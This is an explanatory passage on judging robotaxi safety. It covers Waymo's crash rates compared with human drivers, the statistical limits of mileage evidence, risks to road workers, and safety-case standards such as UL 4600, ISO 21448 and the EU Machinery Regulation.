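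Kalra and Paddock made this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, when test fleets were small. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they got 275 million miles, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. A fleet with the same death rate would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. They concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting the cars into service.

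Waymo has since driven a comparable distance while carrying passengers, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But *Data*, a news article about its Phoenix service, describes a fatal crash in September 2025, in which a motorcyclist rode into the back of a Waymo, fell, and was hit by another car. With one death in 271.3 million miles, the upper limit on the death rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, so the figures cannot show that the rate is below the national average. This death counts regardless of who was at fault, because the national figure also includes every death.

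The comparison is also rough because the national rate counts people killed, whereas a fleet's record usually counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count but may add only one death. Waymo illustrates the size of this effect with US police reports for 2022, which list 10.5 million vehicles in 5.9 million crashes. Waymo's page does not report deaths separately because the company considers its mileage too low to detect a difference.

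The software also changes over those miles. Waymo drove about 92 million miles in its four largest markets in the first half of 2026, or about 3.5 million a week, judging by the totals on its page and in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). If a release stays in service for four weeks without a death, its miles alone support an upper limit of about 21 deaths per 100 million miles, 19 times the national rate. An assessor can count miles driven on earlier releases as evidence only after examining what the update changed.

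### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo divides its reported crashes by its mileage and compares the result with a human rate calculated from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

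The method comes from peer-reviewed work, most recently a 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, which covered 56.7 million miles. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead read the reports that companies must file about crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four urban areas. A third comparison, by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, used insurance claims.

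| Source | Driverless miles | What it counts | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% lower |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% lower |
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Crashes that injure pedestrians | 92% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | Crashes that a person would report to police | 68% lower |
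| Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Claims for bodily injury | 92% lower |

Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers after correcting for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

Teoh and colleagues' result depends on judgement about which crashes to exclude, but it has a large margin for error. They counted 64 Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 reportable crashes. The results for single cities are less certain. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and a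 rate 4% above the human one in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because it covers only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag, and human drivers would have only about two crashes over that distance at their overall rate.

Empty cars are a more serious difficulty, because a robotaxi between trips has nobody inside to hurt. In the preprint *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passengers. In the crashes Jang compared, somebody was injured in 28% of those involving automated cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied automated cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. These are shares of crashes, so they do not show how much of Waymo's reduction per mile comes from empty cars. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and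 that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflates are also 82% less frequent. This is a good reply, but it does not show how many injuries were avoided because cars were empty.

The companies also write the crash descriptions themselves. When Jang had a language model read them, it recognised only seven of the 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. People may do better, but an assessor should check each description against the recorded damage.

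Critics also dispute the benchmark. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human bar "way too low" in its headline, and the human average does include drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo says that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so it cannot calculate their crash rate. The insurance study partly addresses this criticism by comparing Waymo only with people driving recent car models, and Waymo still had 90% fewer bodily injury claims.

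Together, these studies make it very likely that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on the city streets studied. The results do not apply to other companies, which do not publish enough mileage data for the same comparison.

### Why a good average does not protect road workers

The comparisons exclude freeways, so they contain no evidence about the risk to people working in a closed freeway lane. Potter reports Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes and the California regulator's finding that Waymo's driverless freeway service was "an imminent hazard to public safety". The claim and the finding can both be true because they concern different roads and different people.

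Even an average that included freeways could hide a danger to road workers. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo's benchmark predicts about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and its cars had about three. Suppose human drivers hit one road worker every billion miles, and a fault made Waymo's cars hit one every 100 million. The workers would face ten times the risk, but the fault would add only about three crashes, and the overall reduction would fall only from about 95% to 90%.

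Crash records also omit near misses, such as a car entering a closed lane without hitting anything. According to *Data*, federal records showed no Waymo incident related to freeway construction in Phoenix, although Waymo's cars had driven into construction zones there in April 2026.

An assessor should therefore ask how often the cars meet each group of people and how often they break the rule that protects that group. To show with 95% confidence that cars wrongly enter at most one closed lane in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 encounters without a wrongful entry. The encounters must also resemble future ones, so 30,000 closures in daylight do not support a claim about night work. Zhao and colleagues similarly argue that mileage is weaker evidence when a car keeps repeating the same easy roads.

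Fleet growth also affects the risk. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that accidents involving Waymos in the city tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, even though the newspaper's analysis found that the crash rate per mile was falling. A worker beside a closed lane is exposed to every car that passes, so the risk to that worker can rise even as each car becomes safer.

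### What a safety case must contain

A safety case brings this evidence together in an argument that others can check. UL 4600, a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and reached its third edition in 2023. To follow it, a developer must state a safety claim, break it into smaller claims, and give evidence for each. The developer must also consider the hazards and mistakes listed in the standard and get an independent assessment. The standard sets no minimum mileage or acceptable crash rate, so the developer has to choose and defend its own.

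For the delivery robot, the top claim could be that it touches nobody while moving on listed streets in daylight and dry conditions. The proof derives this claim from the five groups of assumptions, and each row of the assessor's table gives evidence for one group. The case also has to cover harms outside the proof, such as people tripping over a stationary robot, and explain who maintains the robot and what happens after an incident.

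UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims remain true in service. The company could count stops with braking below 2 metres per second squared, people who leave a shop faster than 1.5 metres per second, and control cycles longer than 0.2 seconds. If somebody runs out of a shop at 4 metres per second, the company has to revise its case even if the robot was nowhere near. Such counts can reveal a false assumption long before there are enough injuries to analyse statistically.

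ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers dangers that arise when a road vehicle's design does not suit the situation. The developer describes the intended function and its limits, then looks for conditions that could make the vehicle behave dangerously, such as low sun behind a traffic light. The developer must show through tests that the risk in known scenarios is acceptable. It must also argue that the risk from unknown scenarios is low enough, usually using a mixture of random tests, searches for failures and road driving. After release, the developer must keep watching for scenarios it missed.

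Waymo also uses a safety case to decide whether to release new software, and treats the crash comparisons as a later check. This is the right order, because a crash rate can be measured only after the cars have exposed people to the risk.

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery, due to apply from 20 January 2027, will require an independent body to assess a machine before sale if its safety functions rely on machine learning with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour". The regulation replaces a 2006 directive and covers factory robots and many mobile machines, while cars have separate approval rules.

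The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine is meant to change after sale. Learning must not take the machine beyond its defined task and space, or alter its settings in a way that could create a hazard. People must be able to correct the machine at all times. The machine must record data about its safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. A log of safety software versions must remain available for five years after each upload. An assessor can use these records to find out which version was running when somebody was hurt, and whether the evidence in the safety case came from that version or an earlier one.
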